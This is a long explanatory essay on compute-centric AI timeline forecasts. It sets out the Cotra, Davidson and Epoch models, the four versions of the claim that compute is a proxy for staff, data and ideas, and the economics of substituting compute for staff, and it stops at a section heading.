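# Compute as a Proxy for Total AI Investment: A Defense of Compute-Centric Forecasts

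## What compute-centric forecasts calculate, and what critics say they leave out

A compute-centric forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach some level of ability, based mainly on how much calculation developers can afford to put into a system. Researchers call this calculation compute and count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, produced the best-known forecast of this kind to learn whether AI might remake the economy within ten to twenty years, and so whether to spend money on the risks now.

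Critics object that compute-based forecasts leave out other things AI developers need, such as skilled staff, data, experiments and new ideas. One defense is that compute is a proxy for these inputs, meaning that forecasters can measure it in their place because they all rise and fall together. If developers who spend more on compute also spend more on staff and data, and if they can use compute to produce some of the data and ideas, a forecaster may lose little by counting only FLOP. How much forecasters need this defense depends on what they calculate.

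Compute-centric forecasting is older than today's AI. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec projected that human-level AI would arrive around 2010, because supercomputers would by then perform ten trillion operations a second, his estimate for the human brain. Yudkowsky (2021) points out in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not arrive on schedule. In an interview with Filan (2021), the Open Philanthropy analyst Ajeya Cotra said she thought forecasts of that generation had accounted for a computer powerful enough to run a brain, but not for the search for a program that would make the computer behave like one.

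### The terms and the formula

Developers now do that search by training a neural network, which means feeding it many examples and adjusting its internal numbers, or parameters, until its output improves. Training compute is the FLOP used in the run or runs that produce a given model. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a dataset of AI models, estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model in that dataset trained with more than 10^26 FLOP (a one followed by 26 zeros).

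A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that relates a model's prediction error to the resources used to train it. The error has fallen smoothly as those resources grew, so forecasters use the formula to estimate the error of training runs larger than any that developers have tried.

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same result with less compute. In image recognition, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that the best network of 2019 could match AlexNet, the landmark network of 2012, with about 44 times fewer training FLOP. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by a factor for the quality of the algorithms. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, illustrates this by saying that one FLOP with 2025 software might achieve as much as ten with 2020 software. The factor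 therefore needs a base year, which is 2020 in *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021).

The common calculation is then:

**effective compute = dollars spent on the largest training run × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic factor**

The forecaster compares the result with an estimate of the FLOP needed to train the system in question with base-year algorithms. The forecast date is the first year in which effective compute exceeds this requirement.

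Suppose a developer spends $100 million on its largest run and a dollar buys 10^18 FLOP, so the run uses 10^26 FLOP. If algorithms have become ten times as efficient since the base year, the run is equivalent to 10^27 FLOP of base-year compute. If the forecaster puts the requirement at 10^30, the developer is short by a factor of 1,000. If spending then grows fourfold a year, FLOP per dollar grows by a quarter, and algorithmic efficiency doubles, effective compute grows tenfold a year (4 × 1.25 × 2 = 10) and reaches the requirement in three years. Without further algorithmic progress, it grows only fivefold a year and takes a little over four years. If algorithms do keep improving but the true requirement is 10^36, the wait is nine years.

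Because the forecast multiplies its inputs, a tenfold error in the compute requirement moves the date by only one year in this example. An error in a growth rate, however, compounds every year until the forecast ends.

### How three forecasters fill it in

Most later work starts from Cotra's draft report, *Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors* (2020). The report forecasts when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra defined this concretely as a tenfold speed-up in economic growth. She told Filan that she used the date when someone could afford the compute to train one such model as a proxy for its arrival date.

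She based the requirement on biology, since the human brain is the only working example of general intelligence. It's not obvious what counts as the compute that "trained" a brain, so she weighted six possible answers. Epoch AI's 2022 guide to the report lists them as follows.

| Anchor | What Cotra compares training to | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A human brain running from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
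| Neural network, short horizon | A network with the brain's processing power and a short feedback delay | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | As above, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same network with a longer delay | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same network with a very long delay | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

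The remaining 10% covers the chance that every anchor is far too low. The neural network anchors get most of the probability. They start from an estimate that the brain performs about 10^15 FLOP a second, and Cotra's median guess was that a transformative model would have to be about ten times larger than that. They use existing machine learning results to estimate how many examples it takes to train a network of a given size. The "horizon" is how long a model has to act before anyone can tell whether a change to it helped, and it determines how much compute each example takes. It ranges from one second to a billion seconds of the model's experience, and Cotra called it her largest source of uncertainty.

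On the other side of the comparison, Cotra assumed that the price of compute would halve about every two and a half years, that algorithmic progress would halve the compute requirement every two to three years, and that spending on a single training run would, after 2025, double every two years up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest country's GDP. The median date was 2052, with about an 8% chance before 2030. The spread in dates reflects only uncertainty about the requirement. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* objects that price, algorithms and spending were each entered as single numbers, so the final distribution does not reflect her uncertainty about them.

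Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, kept the formula but made the price and algorithm curves depend on research spending, whereas Cotra's depend on time. He used the growth models economists apply to industries in which each improvement takes more effort than the last. He also added a feedback loop in which rising effective compute lets AI take over more of the tasks in software and hardware research, which speeds up both and raises effective compute again.

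He asked how many years would separate AI good enough to take over a fifth of cognitive work at short notice from AI good enough to take over all of it. His best guess was that the second needs 10,000 times the effective compute of the first. A simple calculation from human investment alone puts the gap at about eight years. A fuller model of human investment, with more bottlenecks, gives twelve years, and adding automation reduces that to five. When he let the parameters vary at random within his ranges, the median was three years. According to his shorter post on the framework, his median requirement for the full system was 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. He used the same distribution of requirements as Cotra and still got a median date of 2043, about a decade earlier than hers.

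Epoch AI's Direct Approach model (2023) estimates the training compute needed for transformative AI from a scaling law rather than from biology. The better a language model predicts human text, the more of its output a judge must read to tell it from an expert's. Epoch therefore calculated how much training compute a model would need for its writing to pass for an expert's over about the length of a scientific paper, reasoning that such a model could probably do transformative work. It used a range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for that length. It also included a factor, with a median of 53, because human judges need more text than a perfect statistician to spot the difference. Both the range and the factor came from polls inside Epoch, which calls the factor perhaps the most subjective number in the model.

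Epoch treats the resulting compute requirement as a soft upper bound and adjusts it downward, because there may be ways to achieve good reasoning that use less compute than imitating people. It estimated that the largest training run in 2023 cost $61 million at 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, or about 2.4 × 10^25 physical FLOP. The model gives a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and a median of 2029. Epoch presents this forecast as what extrapolation alone would predict, and warns that this is not its considered view.

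### What has a variable and what does not

Each of these forecasts includes an algorithmic factor as well as compute, and that factor has turned out to matter a great deal. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports John Crox's 2025 comparison of the growth rates in these models with the ones Epoch later measured. Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and on FLOP per dollar, but they expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, and Epoch found a tripling. Effective compute therefore grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold they had expected. At the measured rate, it would grow by twelve orders of magnitude (a factor of 10^12) in under 12 years instead of almost 22. With Epoch's numbers, Davidson's model gives a date of 2030. Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress was the part of her model she had spent the least time on. Her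 main source was the image-recognition result, and she had deliberately assumed slower progress than it showed.

These forecasts represent staff, data and experiments less well. In Cotra's and Epoch's models, algorithms improve at a set rate regardless of who is working on them. Halving the world's supply of AI researchers would not change the date in either model unless someone changed the rate by hand. Davidson comes closest to including staff, because his research spending pays for them, but they enter only as money, with no separate headcount. He says that he models software and compute as inputs but not data or environments, meaning the real or simulated settings in which a system learns by acting. Epoch's model includes data only within the scaling law, so it assumes that developers can find enough. The formula has no term for experimental compute, the FLOP that researchers use on trial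 runs to test ideas. Its spending term covers only the largest run.

### The critiques

**Omitted inputs.** In the formula, ten times the compute means ten times the progress, whether or not the developer has also hired more engineers, found more training text or run more experiments. If any of these is scarce, the extra compute may produce much less progress than expected, in which case the forecast date would be too early. Cotra accepted part of this criticism when she told Filan that developers might be able to afford the compute and know how they would train a transformative model, but still lack the data and environments to do it.

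**Ideas that compute does not produce.** Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, argues that the arrival date depends on the available hardware, what people know about building minds, and how much hardware it takes at each level of knowledge. Only the first is easy to graph. He also doesn't think a multiplier on compute can represent the second, because a new method uses compute in a different way, while the formula treats it as using the same compute more efficiently. If algorithmic progress only reduced the compute needed, he argues, someone with the techniques of 2006 and 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, should be able to play at a professional level. He doesn't believe they could. He notes that the winning entry in 2007 for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged 107 separate models, because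 nobody then had a standard way to use much more compute to get much better answers.

Critics also argue that the link from compute to ability is unreliable, an objection that would stand even if staff, data and ideas were all plentiful. Yudkowsky says that forecasters do not really know that developers can "put in X amount of compute and get out Y result". Cotra's estimate of the compute needed for a transformative model spans about 22 orders of magnitude. Davidson has to assume that some amount of compute would have been enough with the ideas of 2020, given a few years to experiment with it. The scaling law in the Direct Approach is firmer evidence, but it predicts error on text. Getting from there to a date requires a further judgment about how good a model's prose must be before the model can do a scientist's work, and the law came from models trained on internet text rather than on science.

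## What the defense claims

The defense that compute is a proxy for staff, data and ideas can rest on four different claims:

- The growth claim: compute is the input that has changed most.
- The causal claim: compute drives the other inputs, because developers use it to produce data and find ideas.
- The correlation claim: compute merely moves with total investment, so it rises whenever developers spend more on everything.
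- The measurement claim: compute is the input that forecasters can measure.

Each of these claims supports a different kind of forecast, and evidence against one may not refute the others. People often conflate them, for instance by calling compute the most important factor in AI progress.

### Two worlds with the same compute

If one AI developer doubles only its compute, and an otherwise identical developer doubles its compute, staff and data, a forecaster who counts FLOP records the same doubling for both and so makes the same forecast. Yet the second developer should make more progress, because it has the same compute and more staff and data.

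How much more depends on how well extra compute can make up for missing staff and data. Suppose research output starts at 1 in both worlds and doubles whenever the developer doubles everything. The table shows the output of the developer that adds only compute, under three simple assumptions.

| Assumption | One doubling of compute alone | Ten doublings of compute alone | Ten doublings of everything |
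|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs work only in fixed proportions | 1 | 1 | 1,024 |
| Output grows with the square root of compute | 1.4 | 32 | 1,024 |
| Compute, which starts as half of all input, fully replaces the rest | 1.5 | about 510 | 1,024 |

The last two assumptions give almost the same result after one doubling, and a forecaster with a year of noisy data could hardly tell them apart. After ten doublings, their results differ by a factor of 16. The training compute of the largest runs has grown about 4.6-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). At that rate, ten doublings take about four and a half years, less time than most of the forecasts cover.

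Nobody has settled which row is closest to the truth. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) fits two versions of a standard economic model to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In the baseline version, research compute and staff are substitutes, meaning that more of one can largely make up for less of the other. In the other version, which accounts for how large state-of-the-art models have become, they are complements, meaning that a shortage of one limits what the other can achieve. So depending on the version, the same data suggest that a developer could keep making progress by adding only compute, or that it would eventually stall.

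The four claims have different implications for the two worlds. If the growth claim is right, the past looked a little like the world where only compute doubles, because staff grew much less than compute, and AI still advanced quickly. If the causal claim is right, the compute-only world gradually turns into the other one, because the developer uses its extra compute to produce the missing data and ideas. If the correlation claim is right, the compute-only world hardly ever occurs, because a sensible developer would not double compute alone. The measurement claim only explains why the forecaster saw compute double and had no reliable figures for the rest, so it doesn't help to choose between the worlds.

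### Compute has changed most

The researcher Carl Shulman made the growth claim in a comment under *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He wrote that AI progress has come largely from more compute, human research on software, and time. Compute had grown by many orders of magnitude and labor by only a few, so he thought compute should have "pride of place" in a forecasting model. He thought the model should also include labor and time, but that forecasters should put more effort into modeling compute because it was the biggest source of change.

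Suppose that compute grew by eight orders of magnitude and labor by two, and that each order of magnitude of either produced the same gain. Compute would then account for 80% of progress. For labor to account for as much progress as compute, each order of magnitude of labor would have to produce four times the gain of an order of magnitude of compute.

The growth claim supports forecasts in which AI is most likely to reach a given ability in the years when compute grows fastest. Shulman accordingly put extra probability on the next decade or so, when developers would be scaling up quickly, and a lower chance per year on any later period in which inputs stagnate. In *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, told Filan that his guess for the training compute of an AI that could work alongside people in the economy was roughly uniform between 10^26 and 10^36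 FLOP, which gives each order of magnitude a 10% chance. Sevilla put the growth of training compute at fourfold a year, or 0.6 orders of magnitude, so each year adds about 6 percentage points. If developers stopped raising their spending, and only the 35% a year he attributed to better hardware remained, each year would add about 1.3 points. Algorithmic progress would raise both figures.

The growth claim would be wrong if another input grew about as much as compute, or if each unit of growth in another input was worth far more than a unit of growth in compute. Even if the claim holds for the past, it may be a poor guide to what limits progress next. Jacob Cannell, who agreed with Shulman about the importance of hardware, argued in the same thread that computers were nearing the physical limits at which the brain already operates, and concluded that most of the remaining uncertainty was about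 software.

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, objected to inferring an input's importance from its growth. She didn't see how "human labor applied to AI didn't grow much" could lead to "we can ignore human labor", because the amount of labor determines how fast algorithms improve. If a hundred researchers double the efficiency of algorithms every year, the algorithms are about a thousand times as efficient after ten years, but there are still a hundred researchers. A forecaster who credits each input according to its growth would give the researchers no credit. Shulman had not proposed to ignore labor, and the "time" in his list covers some of this effect. The objection applies more strongly to models that leave out both labor and time.

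Shulman conceded that if compute and labor had risen in perfect step, no one could tell from their histories which had contributed more, but he thought other evidence could separate them. Researchers had run old and new software on old and new hardware. They could also look at shocks, such as when shrinking transistors stopped bringing the usual gains in speed, or when graphics chips became available for general computing. Tamay Besiroglu also had data on how well compute and labor predicted results in individual papers and subfields. Shulman thought hardware had contributed more than software, particularly if one also credits hardware with the software advances it made possible. Giving hardware that extra credit depends on the causal claim, which needs its own evidence.

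Kosoy was not convinced, because some old methods seemed hopeless with any amount of hardware. She asked whether alpha-beta pruning, a classic method for searching game moves, could match AlphaGo given some reasonable advantage in compute, and whether chatbots in the style of Eliza, a simple program from the 1960s, could compete with GPT-3.

Mark Xu, another alignment researcher, answered with a model in which every algorithm improves with more compute within a certain range, past which returns fall steeply. A new algorithm may not do much better than an old one within the old one's small range. Its main advantages are that it has a much larger range and converts compute into performance more efficiently. Xu counted only the more efficient conversion as progress in algorithms. He counted the gain from being able to use more compute mainly as progress in hardware.

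This explains Kosoy's examples, because Eliza had long ago reached the end of its range. A developer at the end of an algorithm's range gains almost nothing from more compute until someone finds the next algorithm, and then gains a great deal. Xu's accounting credits most of that gain to compute, although the developer needed both the compute and the new algorithm. In this model, a forecaster can rely on compute alone only if researchers always find the next algorithm in time.

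Kosoy made the same assumption explicit. For Xu's model to support a forecast, she wrote, researchers must find the best algorithm soon after the compute for it becomes available, and one smooth curve must relate compute to performance across very different algorithms. She saw no reason why a single curve should persist. She added that the model might justify using biological figures as upper bounds, but that it does not justify Cotra's neural network anchors, which assume that developers train a brain-sized network with current methods. If current methods stop scaling before that point, developers will have to switch to methods that may need a quite different amount of compute.

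Xu replied that a forecaster can treat the gain from new algorithms as a fairly predictable exchange rate, so that one FLOP in a future year equals a certain number of 2020 FLOP. Kosoy asked what a "2020 FLOP" could mean if no plausible amount of compute would be enough with 2020 algorithms. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who joined the thread, thought that 10^35 FLOP probably would be enough. The disagreement affects the unit of the whole forecast, because effective compute is only well defined if the base-year algorithms could have done the job given enough compute.

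Later work suggests that Xu's model fits some advances better than others. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* distinguishes innovations that depend on large amounts of compute from ones that help at every scale. Layer normalization, which keeps the values inside a network within a steady range, did not need a new range of compute to be useful. It sped up the much smaller networks of 2016, and developers still use it.

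### The chess comparison

In chess, programmers can separate the effects of hardware and software by running an old program on a new computer and a new program on slow hardware. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, used graphs by Hippke to do this in the thread under *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, comparing Fritz, which won the World Computer Chess Championship in 1995, with the much later Stockfish 8.

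With modern software, a team could have won in 1995 while spending about 50 times less on compute than the winner, and with modern hardware, far more than 1,000 times less. By this measure, Christiano wrote, software progress seemed several times less important than hardware progress, even though investment in software had grown much faster. But when he asked what it would take to reach the strength of 2015, software looked far more important, because "you basically just can't scale old algorithms up to modern performance."

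Both results come from the same graphs, which plot the strength of the old and new programs against compute. If the new program needed 50 times less compute at every level of strength, software progress could be described as a factor of 50. The algorithmic factor in the forecasting formula relies on a constant ratio of this kind. But the old program's curve flattens, so the ratio is about 50 at the strength of the 1995 champion, grows as the target rises, and is undefined for targets the old program cannot reach.

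Charlie Steiner, another commenter, showed how the answer can also depend on the date. He suggested that a program's Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, behaves roughly like log(log(compute)) + time, judging the graph by eye and leaving out constants. The first term is the effect of hardware and the second is the effect of better software. If compute grows exponentially, as e^t, the rating is log(t) + t. It then rises at a rate of 1/t + 1, where 1/t is the contribution of hardware and 1 is the contribution of software. Hardware contributes more before t = 1 and software contributes more afterwards, even though hardware improves at the same exponential rate throughout. Steiner warned that chess might be unusual in this respect.

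An AI forecaster wants to know when developers will reach a level that no system has reached yet, which is closer to the question about 2015 than to the one about 1995. Christiano's figure of 50 means that a chess project given 20 years of progress in advance could have matched the leader with 50 times less compute. The figure helps estimate how suddenly one AI project might overtake the rest, but not when developers will reach a new level.

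Shulman objected that new algorithms also work badly on old hardware, which suggests that much software work consists of adapting to larger machines. Steiner replied that modern Stockfish beat historical programs even with the same resources, except on computers so old that they lacked the memory to load it. So in chess, at least, software improvements did much more than adapt programs to better hardware.

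Another reason not to apply the chess ratios to AI is that they measure the compute a program uses while it plays, whereas the forecasts count the compute developers use to train a model. Christiano chose Stockfish 8 over later versions that use neural networks because he wanted to exclude the compute that goes into developing a program.

### Compute drives the other inputs

Matthew Barnett argued for the causal claim in Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* (2023). His broader thesis has three parts. First, AI's most important effect will be to automate labor, which will probably make the economy grow at least ten times faster later this century. Second, the availability of useful compute is, and will probably remain, the most important factor in AI progress. Third, AI performance will be fairly predictable on broad measures, at least over short periods.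 He used this thesis to estimate a 47% chance of transformative AI before 2043.

Barnett argued that data would constrain developers less than compute, and that compute might also explain much of the progress in algorithms. The second point matters more for his thesis, because he accepted that algorithms had contributed about as much as hardware in several fields, including chess. He used this as support for a theory centered on compute, though it seems to count against one, reasoning that such similar rates of progress would be a strange coincidence unless hardware drove both.

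He was less confident in this than his headline thesis suggests. He offered a "prima facie case" that compute matters most, called the conclusion speculative, and recommended that readers adopt it "only tentatively". He added that researchers were still unsure what drives algorithmic progress and even how fast it happens.

The causal claim also plays no part in the timeline model he presented, Epoch's Direct Approach, where algorithms improve at a set rate. If compute drives algorithmic progress, a slowdown in compute should also slow that progress, but in the model it doesn't.

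*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) builds the claim into its forecast. It forecasts time horizon, the evaluation organisation METR's measure of how long a software task an AI agent can complete with 50% accuracy, where a task's length is the time a skilled person would need. Time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In the paper's model, it depends on compute and algorithms, and algorithms improve only through experimental compute, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of time horizon. Ten doublings would then take almost twelve years instead of about six.

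The growth claim alone would imply a milder slowdown. The paper estimates that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year, so if training compute grows 4.6-fold a year, effective compute grows about 16-fold. If the growth rate of compute halved in orders of magnitude, to 2.1-fold a year, effective compute would still grow 7.5-fold a year if algorithms improve independently. If compute drives algorithmic progress, the rate of that progress would halve as well, and effective compute would grow only fourfold. Predicting the effect of a chip shortage or a legal limit on compute therefore requires knowing which of these is right.

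Evidence that algorithms kept improving at full speed while compute stalled would refute the causal claim. So would a software-only singularity, a loop in which AI systems improve their own software ever faster without more hardware. The paper's model assumes that this loop does not occur, which the paper describes as a contestable assumption.

A correlation between compute and algorithmic progress does not show that compute drives the progress, because the influence may run the other way. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute not less* argues that better algorithms lead developers to spend more on compute, especially when the same advance improves both the efficiency and the performance of the best models. Investor enthusiasm could also fund both. In either case, compute and algorithms would rise together, but a cut in compute would harm algorithms much less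 than if compute were the cause.

One of Barnett's arguments treats compute as a physical limit on how much AI anyone can run, rather than as a proxy. He estimated that all the AI hardware in the world in 2023 was worth less than $75 billion at the price of Nvidia's H100 chip, and could perform at most about 10^22 FLOP a second. If a human brain performs 10^15, software as efficient as the brain could have run only about 10 million human-equivalent workers on that hardware. He concluded that AI was very unlikely to transform the economy within four years. By May 2026, the world's AI computing power had reached the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). By Barnett's arithmetic, that could run about 80 million human-equivalent workers, compared with a human labor force that he put at around 3 billion. Extra staff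 or data would not raise this limit unless they made the software more efficient than the brain.

### Compute moves with total investment

The correlation claim requires only that developers who spend more on compute also spend more on staff, data and experiments, in roughly stable proportions. Compute itself doesn't have to cause the gains in ability. A forecaster can still extrapolate from compute to ability because past gains already include the effects of everything else that grew alongside compute.

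This supports a forecast of what will happen if developers keep dividing their money as they have, but not of what will happen if someone changes compute alone. If an export ban halved a company's compute but left it all of its staff and data, a forecaster who relied on the old correlation would treat this as a halving of everything and would probably expect too much damage. Likewise, they would probably expect too much progress if a government gave the company a free supercomputer.

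Evidence that the proportions drift would refute the claim. A forecaster also has to choose which measure of compute to correlate with total investment, because the measures grow at different rates. According to Epoch AI, training compute for the largest run has grown 4.6-fold a year, while spending on the hardware for that run has grown about threefold. OpenAI's total compute stock grew only about 2.2-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. Measured by data center power, OpenAI's capacity roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

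These figures use different units, and better chips explain part of the gap. But if the largest run grows fivefold a year and total capacity threefold, a run that uses a tenth of capacity today would use all of it in about four and a half years. After that, the largest run could grow no faster than total capacity unless developers trained for longer. A forecaster who used the largest run as a proxy for total investment would then see a sharp slowdown, even if investment kept growing at the same rate.

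### Compute can be measured

The measurement claim is the most modest. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper on how regulators might use compute to decide which models deserve scrutiny, gives the main reasons for it. Training compute is a single number that one can easily calculate from a model's specifications or from records of hardware use. Data, by contrast, varies in quality and type, and tests of models' abilities quickly go out of date.

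Epoch AI calls training compute a "useful proxy" for a model's capabilities, citing its link with performance on standard tests. That link is evidence that compute predicts the results of development, but it leaves open whether compute is also a proxy for the staff and data used in development, as the defense needs it to be.

Forecasters have a reason to start with compute because it is easy to measure, but they need a further premise, such as a stable correlation, to justify any date. Adam Shimi made this point in the thread under *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He granted that compute might be the next best thing for estimating dates, but read Yudkowsky as saying that "being the next best thing doesn't mean it's any good."

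The claim would fail if the measurements were too poor to use, or if forecasters could measure total investment directly. Sevilla told Filan that developers of the best models have become more reluctant to share details, and in 2023 Epoch had training compute figures for only 44 of the 70 models it considered notable. Epoch's figures often come from what Sevilla called detective work. Its staff estimated the compute for Google's Gemini Ultra once from the hardware Google was likely to have and the length of training, and once from the model's scores on standard tests. The results were similar, and Epoch settled on about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which could be off by a factor of five.

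An error of that size matters little to a long-run trend, since training compute grows fivefold in a little over a year. Inferring compute from a model's test scores is a bigger problem, because Epoch had to assume that the usual relation between compute and performance held for that model. The estimate is therefore not independent evidence for that relation.

The estimates are even weaker for a developer's total compute, which includes experiments and serving customers. Epoch describes its own figures for the leading developers as "more tentative" than its standard data. So forecasters know most about the largest training run, which is only part of a developer's compute spending.

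## When spending on compute reveals spending on everything else

The correlation claim holds only if developers divide their money between compute, staff and data in fairly stable proportions. Standard economic theory explains how a firm chooses those proportions, based on the prices of its inputs and how well one can replace another. A forecaster can use this theory to work out when compute spending reveals total spending, and how large the error is when it doesn't.

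### How a developer divides its budget

Suppose a developer wants to do a given amount of research as cheaply as possible, using only compute and staff. If the last dollar it spends on compute produces more research than the last dollar it spends on staff, it should move money from staff to compute until both produce the same amount.

To calculate where it stops, economists need a formula for how the inputs combine. A common choice is the constant-elasticity function:

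**F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)H^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))**

Here F is the amount of research, K is research compute in FLOP, H is the number of staff, and γ is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how strongly the ratio of compute to staff responds to a change in their relative price. Compute and staff are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. At exactly 1 the formula would divide by zero, so economists use its limit, K^γ × H^(1−γ), known as Cobb-Douglas.

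If an employee costs w and a FLOP costs r, the cheapest mix satisfies:

**ln(K/H) = σ ln(γ/(1−γ)) + σ ln(w/r)**

The first term on the right is a constant. So when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, the developer buys about σ percent more FLOP per employee. It spends rK on compute and wH on staff, and the ratio of the two sums is:

**rK/wH = constant × (w/r)^(σ−1)**

Compute keeps getting cheaper relative to wages, so w/r keeps rising. The table shows the effect of a tenfold rise in w/r on a developer that starts by spending half its budget on each input.

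| σ | FLOP per employee | Compute spending ÷ staff spending | Compute's share of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | unchanged | falls to a tenth | 9% |
| 0.7 | × 5 | falls to half | 33% |
| 1 | × 10 | unchanged | 50% |
| 2.58 | × 380 | × 38 | 97% |

If σ = 1, a developer buys ten times as many FLOP per employee when the price of compute falls to a tenth, so its budget shares don't change. Compute spending is then an exact proxy for total spending. If compute always takes half the budget, a developer that spends $500 million on compute has a budget of $1 billion, whatever happens to the price of chips.

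At any other value, compute's share of the budget changes as compute gets cheaper. Suppose the whole budget stays at $200 million while the price of compute falls by a factor of ten. At σ = 2.58, compute spending rises from $100 million to $195 million, and a forecaster who still assumes a half share puts the budget at $390 million. At σ = 0, compute spending falls to $18 million, and the forecaster puts the budget at $36 million. The overestimate can hardly get worse, because compute already takes almost the whole budget, so the two now grow together. The underestimate gets worse every time chips get cheaper. The proxy is therefore more reliable when compute and staff are substitutes, which is also when overlooking staff does the least harm.

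Compute-centric forecasts count FLOP rather than dollars, though. At σ = 0, a developer needs a fixed number of FLOP per employee, so doubling FLOP means doubling staff. At σ = 1, price changes alone can raise FLOP per employee tenfold, and a forecaster who equated growth in FLOP with growth in staff would then overestimate staff growth by a factor of ten. When prices change, no value of σ makes both the dollar and FLOP versions of the proxy exact.

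A forecaster who knew σ and the prices could correct for the drift at any value of σ. Accounting for data as well would require its price and a separate elasticity.

### From spending to research effort

Even an exact figure for total spending doesn't measure research effort, because a dollar buys more compute as chips get cheaper. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give two ways to calculate the growth of research effort. One is to average the growth rates of the inputs, weighting each by its share of spending. The other is to subtract the growth of input prices from the growth of total spending. But they say no existing price index suits AI research, since compute prices fall rapidly while wages don't.

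The weighted average uses a common shortcut, treating each input's share of spending as its output elasticity, the percentage by which research grows when that input grows by 1%. The two are equal if a firm minimizes cost in competitive markets. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses this shortcut for research in general. Figures from the US National Science Foundation suggest that labor makes up about 70% of research spending, so the elasticity for cognitive labor is about 0.7.

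For AI research the weights are nearly the reverse. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that compute takes between 59% and 75% of the money, with 67% as their central figure. They estimate that OpenAI's compute has grown about 3.7-fold a year since late 2022 and its staff about 2.3-fold. With those weights, research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. At that rate, effort would grow about 300-fold in five years, and a forecaster who used compute alone would overstate that growth by a factor of about two. By this estimate compute is a fairly good proxy, provided that its share of spending stays near two-thirds, which depends on σ.

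### Measuring the elasticity

The best-known estimates of σ come from factories. Oberfield and Raval estimate it at 0.5 to 0.7 for capital and labor in the United States, but *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a study of labor markets in developing countries, points out that their estimate is for traditional capital, not AI.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu made what they describe as the first estimate of σ for leading AI developers. They assumed that each developer chooses the cheapest mix of research compute and staff, so that the equation for ln(K/H) holds. They then fitted a line to the log of FLOP per employee against the log of w/r and took its slope as σ. Each developer had its own baseline, so a company that always used more compute than the others would not distort the slope.

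Their data cover OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024, and DeepSeek in 2023 and 2024. They report 27 observations, each for one developer in one year, although the years they list add up to 25. Headcounts came from the business database PitchBook, which doesn't separate researchers from other employees. Wages came from the financial statements of DeepMind and OpenAI where available, and otherwise from sources such as job postings and salary websites. They based the price of a FLOP on the rental rates of the chips each developer was probably using.

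They estimated σ from this data at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which rises to 0.66 after allowing for doubts about the data. A σ that high would make compute and staff strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu also tried a version in which research depends on the number of experiments a developer can run near the size of its largest models. The idea is that a developer with larger models needs larger experiments to learn anything useful about them. They defined this number as:

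**E = x × K/T**

T is training compute, and x is the benefit of learning from smaller runs. If experiments at a thousandth of full size are just as informative, x is 1,000. The equation to fit then has an extra term:

**ln(K/H) = constant + σ ln(w/r) + (1−σ) ln T**

This version gave σ = −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and σ = 0 would mean that staff and frontier experiments work only in fixed proportions.

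Both versions start from the fact that research spending on compute grew relative to spending on staff, but they differ on whether the price of compute rose or fell. Suppose a FLOP becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages while the largest training runs become 1,000 times bigger. An experiment of a given size relative to those runs then costs 100 times more relative to wages. If the input is FLOP, developers shifted spending toward compute as it got cheaper, as they would if it could replace staff, whereas if the input is frontier experiments, they spent more on experiments even though the price was rising, as they would if nothing else could replace them.

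Whitfill and Wu didn't settle on either version. The raw-compute version has better data, but adding training compute to the equation changed the estimate of σ, which shouldn't have happened if that version were correct.

### The fixed third

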